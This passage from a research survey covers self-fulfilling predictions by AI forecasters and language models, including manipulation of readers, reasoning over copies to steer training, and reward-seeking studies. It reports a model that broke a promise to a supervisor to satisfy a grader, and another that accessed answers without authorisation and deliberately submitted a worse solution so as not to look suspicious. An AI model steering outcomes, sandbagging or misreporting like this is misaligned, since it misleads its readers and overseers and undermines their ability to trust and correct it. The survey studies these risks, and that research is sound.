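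This difference makes sense under the usual rules of the puzzle. If the predictor always expects people to take both boxes, the large prize is never there, and taking both is the sensible response. An arbitrary prediction can come true because people respond reasonably to the situation it creates. However, the AI in the experiment was not choosing its predictions for accuracy, and only one of its two policies became more accurate. The result therefore concerns how people respond to predictions and leaves open whether a predictor would exploit those responses.

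An expert can score better by lying even when advising a single decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example from earlier work on decision markets. Someone who wants a good result asks an expert about two actions, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. If the expert is honest, the person takes the first action and the expert's expected log score is −0.693. If the expert lies only about the first action, giving it a 20% chance, the person takes the second and the expert's expected score rises to −0.562, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

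The expert can forecast honestly for the action the decision-maker takes and lie only about the other action. Since nobody takes that other action, no outcome exposes the lie. The expert is exploiting the decision-maker's readiness to refuse bad options.

### Influence through copies

A prediction might also help make itself accurate even if nobody reads it. In Treutlein's example of the text that hacks the training process, the model treats its own output as evidence of what earlier copies wrote, because almost the same computation produces both. Philosophers call this kind of dependence *acausal*, since the model's output doesn't cause the earlier ones.

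Treutlein's other example, in which a model has to predict one more than its own last number, shows what happens without such reasoning. In each round, a copy predicts n and the developers train the model on n + 1, so the model never catches up. If the numbers wrap around from 9 to 0, its predictions may cycle. If the developers instead train it on the copy's token, it may settle on one token and become confident in it. Treutlein thought the language models of the time would behave this way.

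A model that reasoned about its copies could work out in advance that the n + 1 rule has no right answer, because the copy gives the same number as the model and the target is always one higher. But when the target is the copy's own token, the model can get a perfect score by predicting any token with certainty, including one that no human would have written.

Mixed training text gives a less extreme case. Suppose people continue a certain prompt with "yes" 60% of the time, and half of the training examples come from people and half from exact copies of the model. If the model and its copies give "yes" a probability of p, the share of "yes" in the training text is 0.3 + 0.5p. This is a reaction function with a slope of one half, although the share depends on p through the copies and not through anyone's reaction to the prediction. The only fixed point is 60%, with an expected log score of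 −0.673. A model that accounts for its copies making the same choice can raise its expected score to −0.638 by giving "yes" 82%, which makes the share of "yes" in the text 71%. If the copies resembled the model less closely, the slope would be lower and the distortion smaller.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same dependence between models in use. An AI that predicts another, highly correlated AI might conclude that their outputs will be about the same, and choose an output that would be self-fulfilling for both. This could happen even if the predicted world doesn't contain the first AI, as long as it contains others trained in similar ways. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a chain in which each output becomes the next input. A predictor that can't tell where it is in the chain, or that cooperates with the others, might choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict.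 This would undermine myopia, since a predictor whose objective covers only its current prediction could still act for the benefit of the chain.

### What the predictor has to aim at

The argument about copies applies only if a model treats its choice as settling what similar models do. A model that counts only what its own output causes would disregard its copies, but it could still manipulate its readers. In both versions, the model must take into account that its output can affect what it predicts, and it must have enough influence to matter. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld accept that an AI may not change the world much with one yes-or-no forecast, but they think the influence may add up over many.

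Most importantly, the predictor has to compare outputs by the scores they would earn after the world has responded. A predictor can want to be accurate without doing this. It could instead keep correcting its forecast to match the chance that the forecast produces, which leads to 10% or 90% in the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a predictor would probably be safer, because it reports what it believes and doesn't select a fixed point to serve a goal. It could still end up at 90%, but it would have no reason to raise its forecast to 97.3%.

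Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that models will generally maximise predictive accuracy. They call it plausible, and consider it notable that even this apparently harmless aim is unsafe. They think a model with some other, unknown aim would be even more dangerous.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will see the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that probability correct. Heitzig accepts this influence, since people consult a forecaster in order to act on the answer, but sees a danger in the predictor having to choose among the three on grounds that the question didn't supply. The 10% and 90% answers have the same expected log score, so a predictor that cared mainly about accuracy could let even the slightest other preference decide whether the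 company succeeds.

Developers could also create this pressure unintentionally. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that if they keep whichever version of a model makes the fewest errors after deployment, they will favour versions whose predictions steer the world, even if no version was trained to do so.

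## Whether training rewards self-fulfilling predictions

A predictor would have to learn to steer the world, and it is hard to see how ordinary language-model training could teach it to. Most of that training uses documents that were already finished. When a model assigns probabilities to the next word of an old news article, its prediction can't change what that word is. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post about the kinds of short-sightedness this training produces, calls the training *consequence-blind* because the right prediction depends only on what the documents contain, not on anything the prediction might cause.

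The commenter who doubted Jose's worry about self-fulfilling prophecies argued that the training loss measures how accurately a model predicts the next word, not how accurate it is about the world in the long run. A model whose aims went wrong during such training might write text that is likely word by word and still harmful, but the loss would give it no reason to prefer text that makes itself true.

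### Why finished text gives no credit for influence

The commenter's point is slightly too strong, because language models do look ahead. To predict the next move in a chess game, a model has to work out how the opponent might reply. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds that transformers, the networks behind current language models, reuse calculations from earlier words when they predict later ones. Training therefore adjusts those calculations to improve predictions across the whole passage, even if this makes the prediction of the very next word somewhat less accurate. For example, when a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving the tower's location before it needs that information to predict a word.

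Preparing for later words is different from choosing words that make the rest easier to predict. During training, the software shows the model the document's actual next word, whatever the model predicted. Suppose 60% of the documents with a certain opening continue with a word after which the following word is a coin toss. The other 40% continue with a word after which the following word is always the same. A model could report the honest 40% for this easy branch, or exaggerate and give it 90%:

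| Probability given to the easy branch | Loss on the first word | Loss on the second word in training documents | Loss on the second word in the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.673 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| 90% | 1.424 | 0.416 | 0.069 |

Exaggerating more than doubles the loss on the first word and doesn't change the training loss on the second. Exaggerating would help only if developers scored the model on text it had written. A toy model in the comments under the post uses separate components for the two predictions and leads to the same conclusion.

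*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, another forum post, considers the case where the training text does depend on the model's answers. In its example, developers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells and then immediately train it on papers about that material. If papers about pyrite tend to be nonsense and papers about hematite are clear, the model might answer "hematite" because the text that follows will be easier to predict.

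A commenter called interstice replied that the usual training method wouldn't teach this. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its current error. If the model predicts that the EU will pass a law about potatoes and the law in the text is about corn, the adjustment makes "corn" more likely. No step compares whole courses of events to see which would have been easier to predict. When predictions affect the data, this kind of training may settle at a fixed point, but it will be the first one training reaches, not the one with the lowest error. In the bank-run example, training would repeatedly correct the prediction and never reach the exaggerated 97.3%.

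The reply also depends on how the model produces its answers. If it samples from its probabilities, "pyrite" appears with the probability the model assigns it, however confusing the papers are. If it searches for the single most probable long passage, it may avoid "pyrite" because any particular confusing paper is improbable. The post's author accepted that a model with self-consistent probabilities would avoid the mistake, but expected practical systems to compare a handful of possible stories using rules of thumb and to have human-like biases.

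### What the training data leave undecided

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* makes a stronger claim about finished text. It says that a model would predict badly if it took its own influence into account, so training would constantly push against doing so. This is true of a model that wrongly treats last year's article as something it can influence. But a model that correctly estimated its influence on that article as zero would make exactly the same prediction as a model that ignored influence, so the two would have the same loss on every training document.

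Two models could behave differently once people read their forecasts. One might report how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the forecast, while the other might look for a number that stays accurate after it is published. The training data contain no case in which the model's prediction changed its target, so they can't show which response is right. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* says it is "not at all clear" what a model that is predicting itself should output.

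The post adds that larger models often detect that they are generating text rather than predicting an existing document, because generated text gradually drifts away from anything in the training data. One commenter doubted that a model would write that it was generating text without being prompted to, and another reported seeing a model do so but couldn't share the outputs.

This gap in the data makes behaviour in use hard to predict, but it doesn't make steering likely. A capable model could infer from general knowledge that some forecasts cause bank runs, but that gives it no reason to prefer those forecasts. Steering requires comparing the later scores that different forecasts would lead to, and training on finished text never rewards that comparison.

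So the third view is strong for a model that has seen only finished text. According to Jose's post, keeping a model in that condition would require developers to give up reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's outputs determine how it changes, and the model might do poorly at predicting futures in which everyone uses it. Companies have not been willing to accept these drawbacks.

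### Scoring forecasts on live outcomes

Several groups now train language models specifically to forecast events. They use reinforcement learning, which means they score the answers a model produces and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Most use events that have already happened but that the model hasn't read about, because waiting for events to happen is slow.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions of this kind, showing it only news published before each forecast date. They tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and it beat a model seven times its size. They describe real-world outcomes as "independent of the model", which is true of their training questions because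 the answers were settled before training began. They were also exploring feedback loops in deployed forecasters but did not evaluate them in this study.

Outcomes may not stay independent of such forecasts once people use them. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and tested its forecasts by simulating trades on the market Polymarket. Because the trades were simulated, they couldn't move prices as real trades can. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* presents automated forecasting as a way to improve decisions across the economy and in government. If officials act on a forecast and developers then train on the outcome, the training data will include the forecast's effects.

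In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a live version of this training. Every evening at 20:00, their system gives a model 500 questions about events due the next day. The model searches the web and gives a probability for each. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes and updates the model. It discards questions whose outcomes aren't available by then, which made up about 36% of the total over five days of observation. Three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days.

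Some questions in *FutureWorld* are about things that no forecast could affect, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. Others are about choices, such as which words Google's executives will use on an earnings call. Executives could change their words after reading a forecast, but they had no reason to read one from a small research model. Because the model is trained on how its forecasts turn out, training could reward self-fulfilling forecasts if people who could affect the outcomes read them.

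Even with an audience, this training might not reward steering, because of how it compares forecasts. Both studies have the model make four attempts at each question and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. All four are scored on the same outcome. Suppose the newspaper's AI considers announcing a 90% or a 97.3% chance of a bank run, and the newspaper prints one of the two:

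| Forecast the newspaper prints | True chance of a run | Expected log score of the 90% forecast | Expected log score of the 97.3% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 | −0.386 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | −0.243 | −0.252 |

If each forecast is scored on the outcome it would bring about, 97.3% scores −0.252 and beats 90%, which scores −0.325. If both are scored on the same outcome, 90% wins whichever one the newspaper prints. The printed forecast frightens depositors, which makes the outcome easier to predict, but this helps its rival too, so it gains no advantage. For small differences between forecasts, the reward for influence cancels out, leaving only the ordinary pressure to match the outcome. Training could still lead the model to forecast 90% rather than 10%, but it wouldn't teach the model to exaggerate.

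The cancellation does not happen when each prediction has its own audience and outcome. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains a model under those conditions. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who work on it, the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company releases new versions frequently throughout the day and trains them on which suggestions people accept.

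Accepting a suggestion makes the prediction true, so the training rewards predictions that come true after the programmer has seen them, whether or not the programmer would have written the same code unprompted. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Most of the improvement apparently came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected, which is a harmless way to raise the score. These figures give no evidence that the model learned to change what programmers wanted to write, but such an effect would be hard to detect from them, because a suggestion counts as accepted whether it matched what the programmer already intended or changed their mind.

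### Keeping the models that look accurate

Developers who never train on live outcomes can still reward models for influencing those outcomes by keeping whichever deployed model makes the fewest errors. The most carefully worked-out case comes from medicine, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023).

Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they don't get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

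The usual check on such a model is its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Some made-up survival rates show how the check can fail. Suppose that half the patients have each type of tumour:

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival overall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
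| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than other patients. Its use has widened that difference, so the model appears to have improved, even though one patient in ten dies who would otherwise have lived.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases exist in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They list eight combinations of the old policy, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and whether the AUC rose or fell. The model is harmful in two of the four combinations where the AUC rose and two of the four where it fell. A hospital therefore can't tell from a change in AUC whether the model helped unless it also knows the old policy and the kind of outcome. In their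 simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 even though the treatment effects were not extreme. The study used no patient data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real hospitals.

A calibration check would flag the model in the example. It gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% of them survived, so it is no longer calibrated. Its forecast was also not self-fulfilling in the strict sense of f(p) = p. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any model whose AUC doesn't fall after deployment. They also prove that a model calibrated both on the old data and after deployment can have changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. Losing calibration can therefore be a sign that a model is useful.

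When a model loses calibration, the usual response is to retrain it on recent patients, which here would hide the harm. The new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 20% of them would survive. The forecast would then be a true fixed point and would pass both checks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that guidance from American and European medical regulators concentrates on monitoring predictive performance. They recommend trials that randomly choose which caregivers get the model and then compare how the patients fare.

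Testing a model on a small group first can mislead a developer, because the group may react to predictions differently from the wider population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what a developer can infer from a sample of users when both the sample and the population react to predictions. In the worst case, the sample "deceptively fulfills" the predictions while the population does the opposite. For example, a navigation company might test its app in San Francisco, where drivers trust it and follow its predictions, and then release it across the Bay Area, where drivers avoid whatever it predicts. The model would look accurate in the test because drivers followed its predictions, and that accuracy would disappear on release.

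To illustrate, Rodemann and colleagues used German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Two weeks later, at least one recorded detail had changed for 1,816 of them (3%), and the researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model's predictions. They calculated that, with 95% probability, the model's loss in the population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.30. Ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this and the reactions for 0.29. For comparison, a forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of 0.69. The 0.30 is an upper limit, and nobody observed a gap that large. It still shows how quickly guarantees weaken when even a few people react. In this analysis, the first model, trained before anyone had seen a prediction, has the best guarantee.

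A developer who wants to preserve the advantages of finished text therefore has to watch both the training data and the decisions about which model to release, retrain or withdraw. The effects of predictions can influence those decisions, and *consequence-invariant training* is an attempt to keep those effects out of all these decisions.

### Training on how people react

A more direct way to reward influence is to train a model on its audience's reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. It wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model only on the version that the majority preferred.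 They instructed the models to stay truthful in the prompts for these texts.

They measured success by pitting the trained model against the original, and used a further language model to look for false or harmful content:

| Model and task | Win rate above 50%, in percentage points | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
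| Llama, sales | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Llama, elections | 4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Llama, social media | 2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |

A second method, which also trained the models to predict the audience's comments, raised Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media further, to 4.79%. Across both models and five kinds of problem, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, the problem got worse in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell under both methods.

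Training did make Llama's sales pitches more persuasive to people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of Llama's pitches, and the participants preferred the one from the model trained with the second method in 520 of 925 cases. But persuasion and falsehood did not always rise together. Qwen's false sales claims rose by more than half although its sales hardly improved, and Llama became both more popular and more truthful on social media. Most of the rates are also low in absolute terms. The results suggest that selecting for reactions often changes honesty as a side effect, in a direction that is hard to predict.

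The selection kept text for its effect on readers, as a filter for self-fulfilling predictions would. But the texts were pitches and posts rather than forecasts, and the audience chose them by preference rather than accuracy. The selection was also mild, since it kept one of two versions and ran for only one round, whereas a company can repeat the process and let its effects build up.

### Text that earlier models influenced

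Model outputs also become training data for later models. Documents about AI are a special case, because a model trained on them is trained on predictions about systems like itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such predictions makes them come true.

They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what they read about AI. One read ordinary web text, and another read a version from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two read ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations. Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of written scenarios. The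 invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not those in the other. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| What the model read about AI | Questions like the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

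Stories of good behaviour had by far the larger effect, and it carried over to situations the stories didn't cover. Stories of bad behaviour added six percentage points on the first set and nothing on the second.

The models then went through further training to make them helpful and safe. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model that had read about good behaviour. The model that had read about bad behaviour also did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove in later training. Predictions of misalignment can thus make a model more misaligned at first but less misaligned after further training. These results all come from multiple-choice questions,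 and a model might behave differently when it acts in the world.

Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents, so the experiment shows that text from existing models can change how new ones behave. The models that wrote the text did not benefit from this effect. Predictions can therefore come true by entering the training data of later models, even if no model has a reason to aim for this. Developers would create such a reason if they kept using models whose predictions about their successors had proved accurate. A model could also have one if it reasoned about its copies, as in Treutlein's example of the text that takes over the training data.

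Removing model-written text from future training data would weaken the loop but wouldn't settle how a model should predict itself. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also considers deliberately adding such text so that models learn good expectations of models. It warns that a model might infer that it differs from the models described in that text and behave differently.

### How much of a predictor is left

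The argument from finished text applies to a model just after pretraining, the long first stage of training on existing documents. Companies then train the model further, and by 2026 this includes a lot of reinforcement learning. After that, the model's probabilities partly reflect which outputs scored well, so they are no longer estimates of which word would come next in some collection of documents.

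"Predictor" exactly describes a model that has had only the first stage of training. It also fits a specialised forecaster reasonably well, since the forecaster's answer is a probability graded with a scoring rule. But the forecasters in *FutureWorld* also choose what to search for, read the results and reason before they answer, and training reinforces the whole sequence if the final number scores well. For a general assistant that writes software or runs errands, "predictor" mostly describes how its training began.

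Reinforcement learning may produce a model that chooses outputs by the scores they will get, which the steering argument lacked. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Any difference in behaviour between the copies then comes from what they believe about the grader and the leadership.

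In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they said it rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader more often on style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. None of the versions had received the safety training that companies add before release, so released models may be less influenced by the grader.

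Højmark and colleagues also cite an incident from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It chose its output by working out how a reader would react, although the scoring of finished text does not require this.

A forecaster with this disposition would announce 97.3% in the bank-run example if it believed that its score depended on what happened after people read its forecast. This is an extrapolation, because Højmark and colleagues tested promises and coding style, not forecasts. They define reward-seeking by what a model believes about its grader, and note that the model can be wrong about what the grader rewards or whether a grader exists. So even if developers had only ever scored forecasts of settled events, their model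 could expect its published forecasts to be scored and choose them to score well.

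## What models do when they predict reactions to their own words

A model that chose forecasts for their effect on readers would first have to predict that effect. Chat software offers a simple way to test how well models do this. A conversation is one continuous text, with markers that show whose turn it is. The software normally stops the model at the end of the assistant's turn and waits for the user to type. If it instead opens a user turn and lets the model continue, the model writes the user's reply.

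The model predicts the reader's reply before the reader has seen its message, using only the conversation so far and how people answer such messages in its training text. It will predict the same reply for two readers whose earlier messages look alike, even if one of them has already decided to do the opposite of what it predicts.

This matters more because most of the training text records what happened after people's words, not the model's own, and people usually have reasons for what they write.

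### Words as evidence and words as acts

Take 1,000 banks, of which 100 are in trouble. People publish warnings about 80 of the troubled banks, because insiders talk, and about 45 of the 900 sound ones. A customer who reads a warning looks for other signs, such as a queue outside, before acting. If the bank is in trouble, the customer withdraws their money 90% of the time, and if it is sound, 20% of the time. A model that knows nothing about a particular bank then writes a warning about it:

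| Who wrote the warning | Chance that the bank is in trouble | Chance that the customer withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| People, for their own reasons | 64% | 64.8% |
| A model that picked the bank at random | 10% | 27% |

The first row gives p(reaction | text), the probability of a withdrawal among cases in which such a warning appeared. The second gives p(reaction | do(text)), the probability of a withdrawal if someone inserts the warning from outside. The "do" notation comes from the mathematics of causation and marks an intervention, so the inserted warning is not evidence of the conditions that usually lead to one. The warning itself frightens some customers, but the 64.8% figure also reflects the bad news that a human warning normally signals.

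A model trained on the human warnings will predict 64.8% after any warning, including one it has just made up, because it processes its own words exactly as it would a human author's. It therefore treats a warning it drew at random as evidence that whoever wrote it knew something.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this mistake an *auto-suggestive delusion*. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model that learns from records of the expert's choices, without seeing what the expert knew, correctly predicts a prize after each choice. When the model picks a box itself, it finds the prize only half the time, but it still predicts a prize with certainty.

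The error disappears if the model has the information the expert had. For example, if the prompt establishes that the bank is sound, both probabilities in the table become 20%. The delusion should therefore be worst on questions where human authors had private knowledge that the model lacks.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader who can tell which way a share price is about to move. A model that imitates the trader without this knowledge buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way. In another example, a model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, and becomes more confident of this once the guess is part of the text. A larger model trained on more data of the same kind would make the same mistake, because these predictions are correct for the people who produced the data.

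The delusion also makes a model worse at checking whether its own forecasts would come true. Suppose the forecasters in the training text were well calibrated, so that bank runs followed 90% of their 90% forecasts and 10% of their 10% forecasts. If the model knows nothing else about the bank, its probability of a run after a forecast of p is p. Every forecast then looks like a fixed point, although only 10%, 60% and 90% were accurate in the newspaper example. The model could not use these probabilities to filter out inaccurate forecasts, and neither could a person who relied on the model's simulated reactions.

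Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates the delusion, and they show the improvement in small models that play simple games. In the bank example, the model would issue warnings at random and train on what customers did next. Withdrawals would follow 27% of its warnings, so it would learn to predict a 27% chance of withdrawals after a warning.

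They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback also trains a model on its own outputs, so today's assistants may suffer less from the delusion than models that have only been pretrained. But a rater's opinion of an answer doesn't show what a reader did after reading it. Training on what readers did would also give the model examples of its own words changing what happened next, which finished text lacks. A forecaster needs an accurate reaction function to give readers an honest forecast, and it could use the same function to manipulate them.

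### From GPT-3 to simulated users

The earliest evidence on how language models predict reactions to their own words is anecdotal. In 2022, Jose mentioned informal tests of GPT-3 in one sentence of *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, without giving prompts or counts. His impression was that the model simply wrote plausible reactions.

The same year, Treutlein tried GPT-3 on two problems in which the right answer could depend on the model's own answer. He said he had cherry-picked the completions he showed, and noted that the dependence exists only if someone uses GPT-3's completions to create the correct answers. Without that step, the trials show only how GPT-3 continued a text about self-reference, not how it would handle a prediction that affected its target.

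*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, April 2026) reports a much larger test. Eleven open-weight models answered maths, science and instruction-following questions, and each model then wrote the user's next message. Another language model judged whether that message reacted to the answer, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

When the software always chose the most probable token, the models almost never wrote a real reaction. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 42% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest, but the share of real reactions to those answers never exceeded 1%. Each family tended to fail in its own way:

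| Model family | Most common failure | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Repeats the user's original question | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss | Repeats the assistant's answer | 70.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | Continues planning as the assistant | 43.0% |

Some of the ability was hidden. When the software sampled from the models' full probabilities, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of real reactions rose from 0% to 22% on the maths problems and from 1.5% to 36% on a set of hard science questions. Cutting off the end of the answer also helped some models. GLM-4.7 then reacted in 55% of the maths cases, up from 1%, for example by asking the assistant to finish.

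The test questions may explain part of the low reaction rates, because someone who has just received the correct answer to a maths problem often has nothing to add. On real conversations about health, a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters reacted to the previous answer 37% of the time, but it almost never did so on the test questions. The study didn't measure whether the reactions resembled what a person would have written. It does show that a model can answer very well and still have a poor default prediction of what comes next.

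Shekkizhar and colleagues then trained the small model to give answers that lead to better conversations, judging each answer partly by simulated later turns. They didn't train it to write users' messages, but its rate of real reactions to the health conversations rose to 47% with reinforcement learning and 54% with supervised training. The supervised version became much worse at maths. This preliminary experiment on one model suggests that rewarding answers for what follows them can also make a model better at anticipating readers.

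A developer can also train a model specifically to predict users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the person's side of about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They measured its *perplexity* on people's messages from a separate collection of conversations. A perplexity of 15 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

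| Model | Perplexity from the conversation alone | Perplexity with a summary of what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, pretraining only | 90.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained as an assistant | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 14.9 | 7.4 |

The results in the second column overstate how well all three models predict, because GPT-4o wrote each summary after reading the whole conversation, including the messages the models had to predict. UserLM-8b is far ahead in the first column too.

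The ChatGPT conversations also largely avoid the problem of hidden knowledge. A person who warns about a bank may know something that never appears in the text, but ChatGPT's messages depended mostly on the conversation, which UserLM-8b could see. The reactions UserLM-8b learned from should therefore be close to the real effects of an assistant's words, at least for assistants like ChatGPT in those conversations.

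Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which they instructed to play a user. In one test, the simulated user asked a question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and suggested a different topic. GPT-4o dropped the original question 29% of the time, compared with 5% for UserLM-8b. In another test, the assistant asked the user to answer their own question. GPT-4o tried to do so 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation where the real person had.

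The first two tests have no human figures for comparison, so they don't show exactly how far GPT-4o was from real behaviour. But the pattern suggests that an assistant predicts readers will be more cooperative than they are. If it used those predictions to check a forecast, it would overestimate how many people would do what the forecast described.

This bias also affected how capable GPT-4o appeared as an assistant. It solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Larger assistant models were not reliably better at playing users, whereas the 8-billion-parameter UserLM beat the 1-billion-parameter version on every measure.

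Models may do better when asked directly how a message affects a group of people. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* the same year. When an experiment randomly assigns messages to participants, the message a participant receives carries no information about that participant. The results therefore measure p(reaction | do(text)), and a model that predicts them well has learned something about effects as well as associations. But it may not apply this knowledge when it continues its own conversation, where nothing in the text marks its last message as an experiment.

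### Predicting their own behaviour

To find a forecast that stays accurate after publication, a model also has to predict correctly what it will publish. Text by other authors can make this prediction wrong too. Douglas and colleagues describe a three-round game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

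Douglas and colleagues consider a model that learns from random players and then has to play like a winner. Two thirds of the random players who won had started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more diamonds and win every time. Its first move reflects how the random players would have continued, not how the model itself would continue. They call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

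In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. They asked a model a hypothetical question about a prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be. They then ran the prompt separately and compared the prediction with the actual response. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

At first, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each of them on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task. They also trained other models on the same examples, to see whether an outsider could learn to predict the model equally well:

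| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy before training | Its own accuracy after training | Accuracy of another trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was generally more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama did. More examples didn't close the gap. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its self-predictions also changed, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had seen no examples of self-prediction since the change.

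Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its answer and then identifies the relevant property of that answer. This resembles the top of the stack Jose imagined, in which a model contains cruder versions of itself. Training also made Llama much better at estimating its probability of giving each of several answers. An internal filter would need this kind of information to preserve the usual relative odds of the outputs it keeps.

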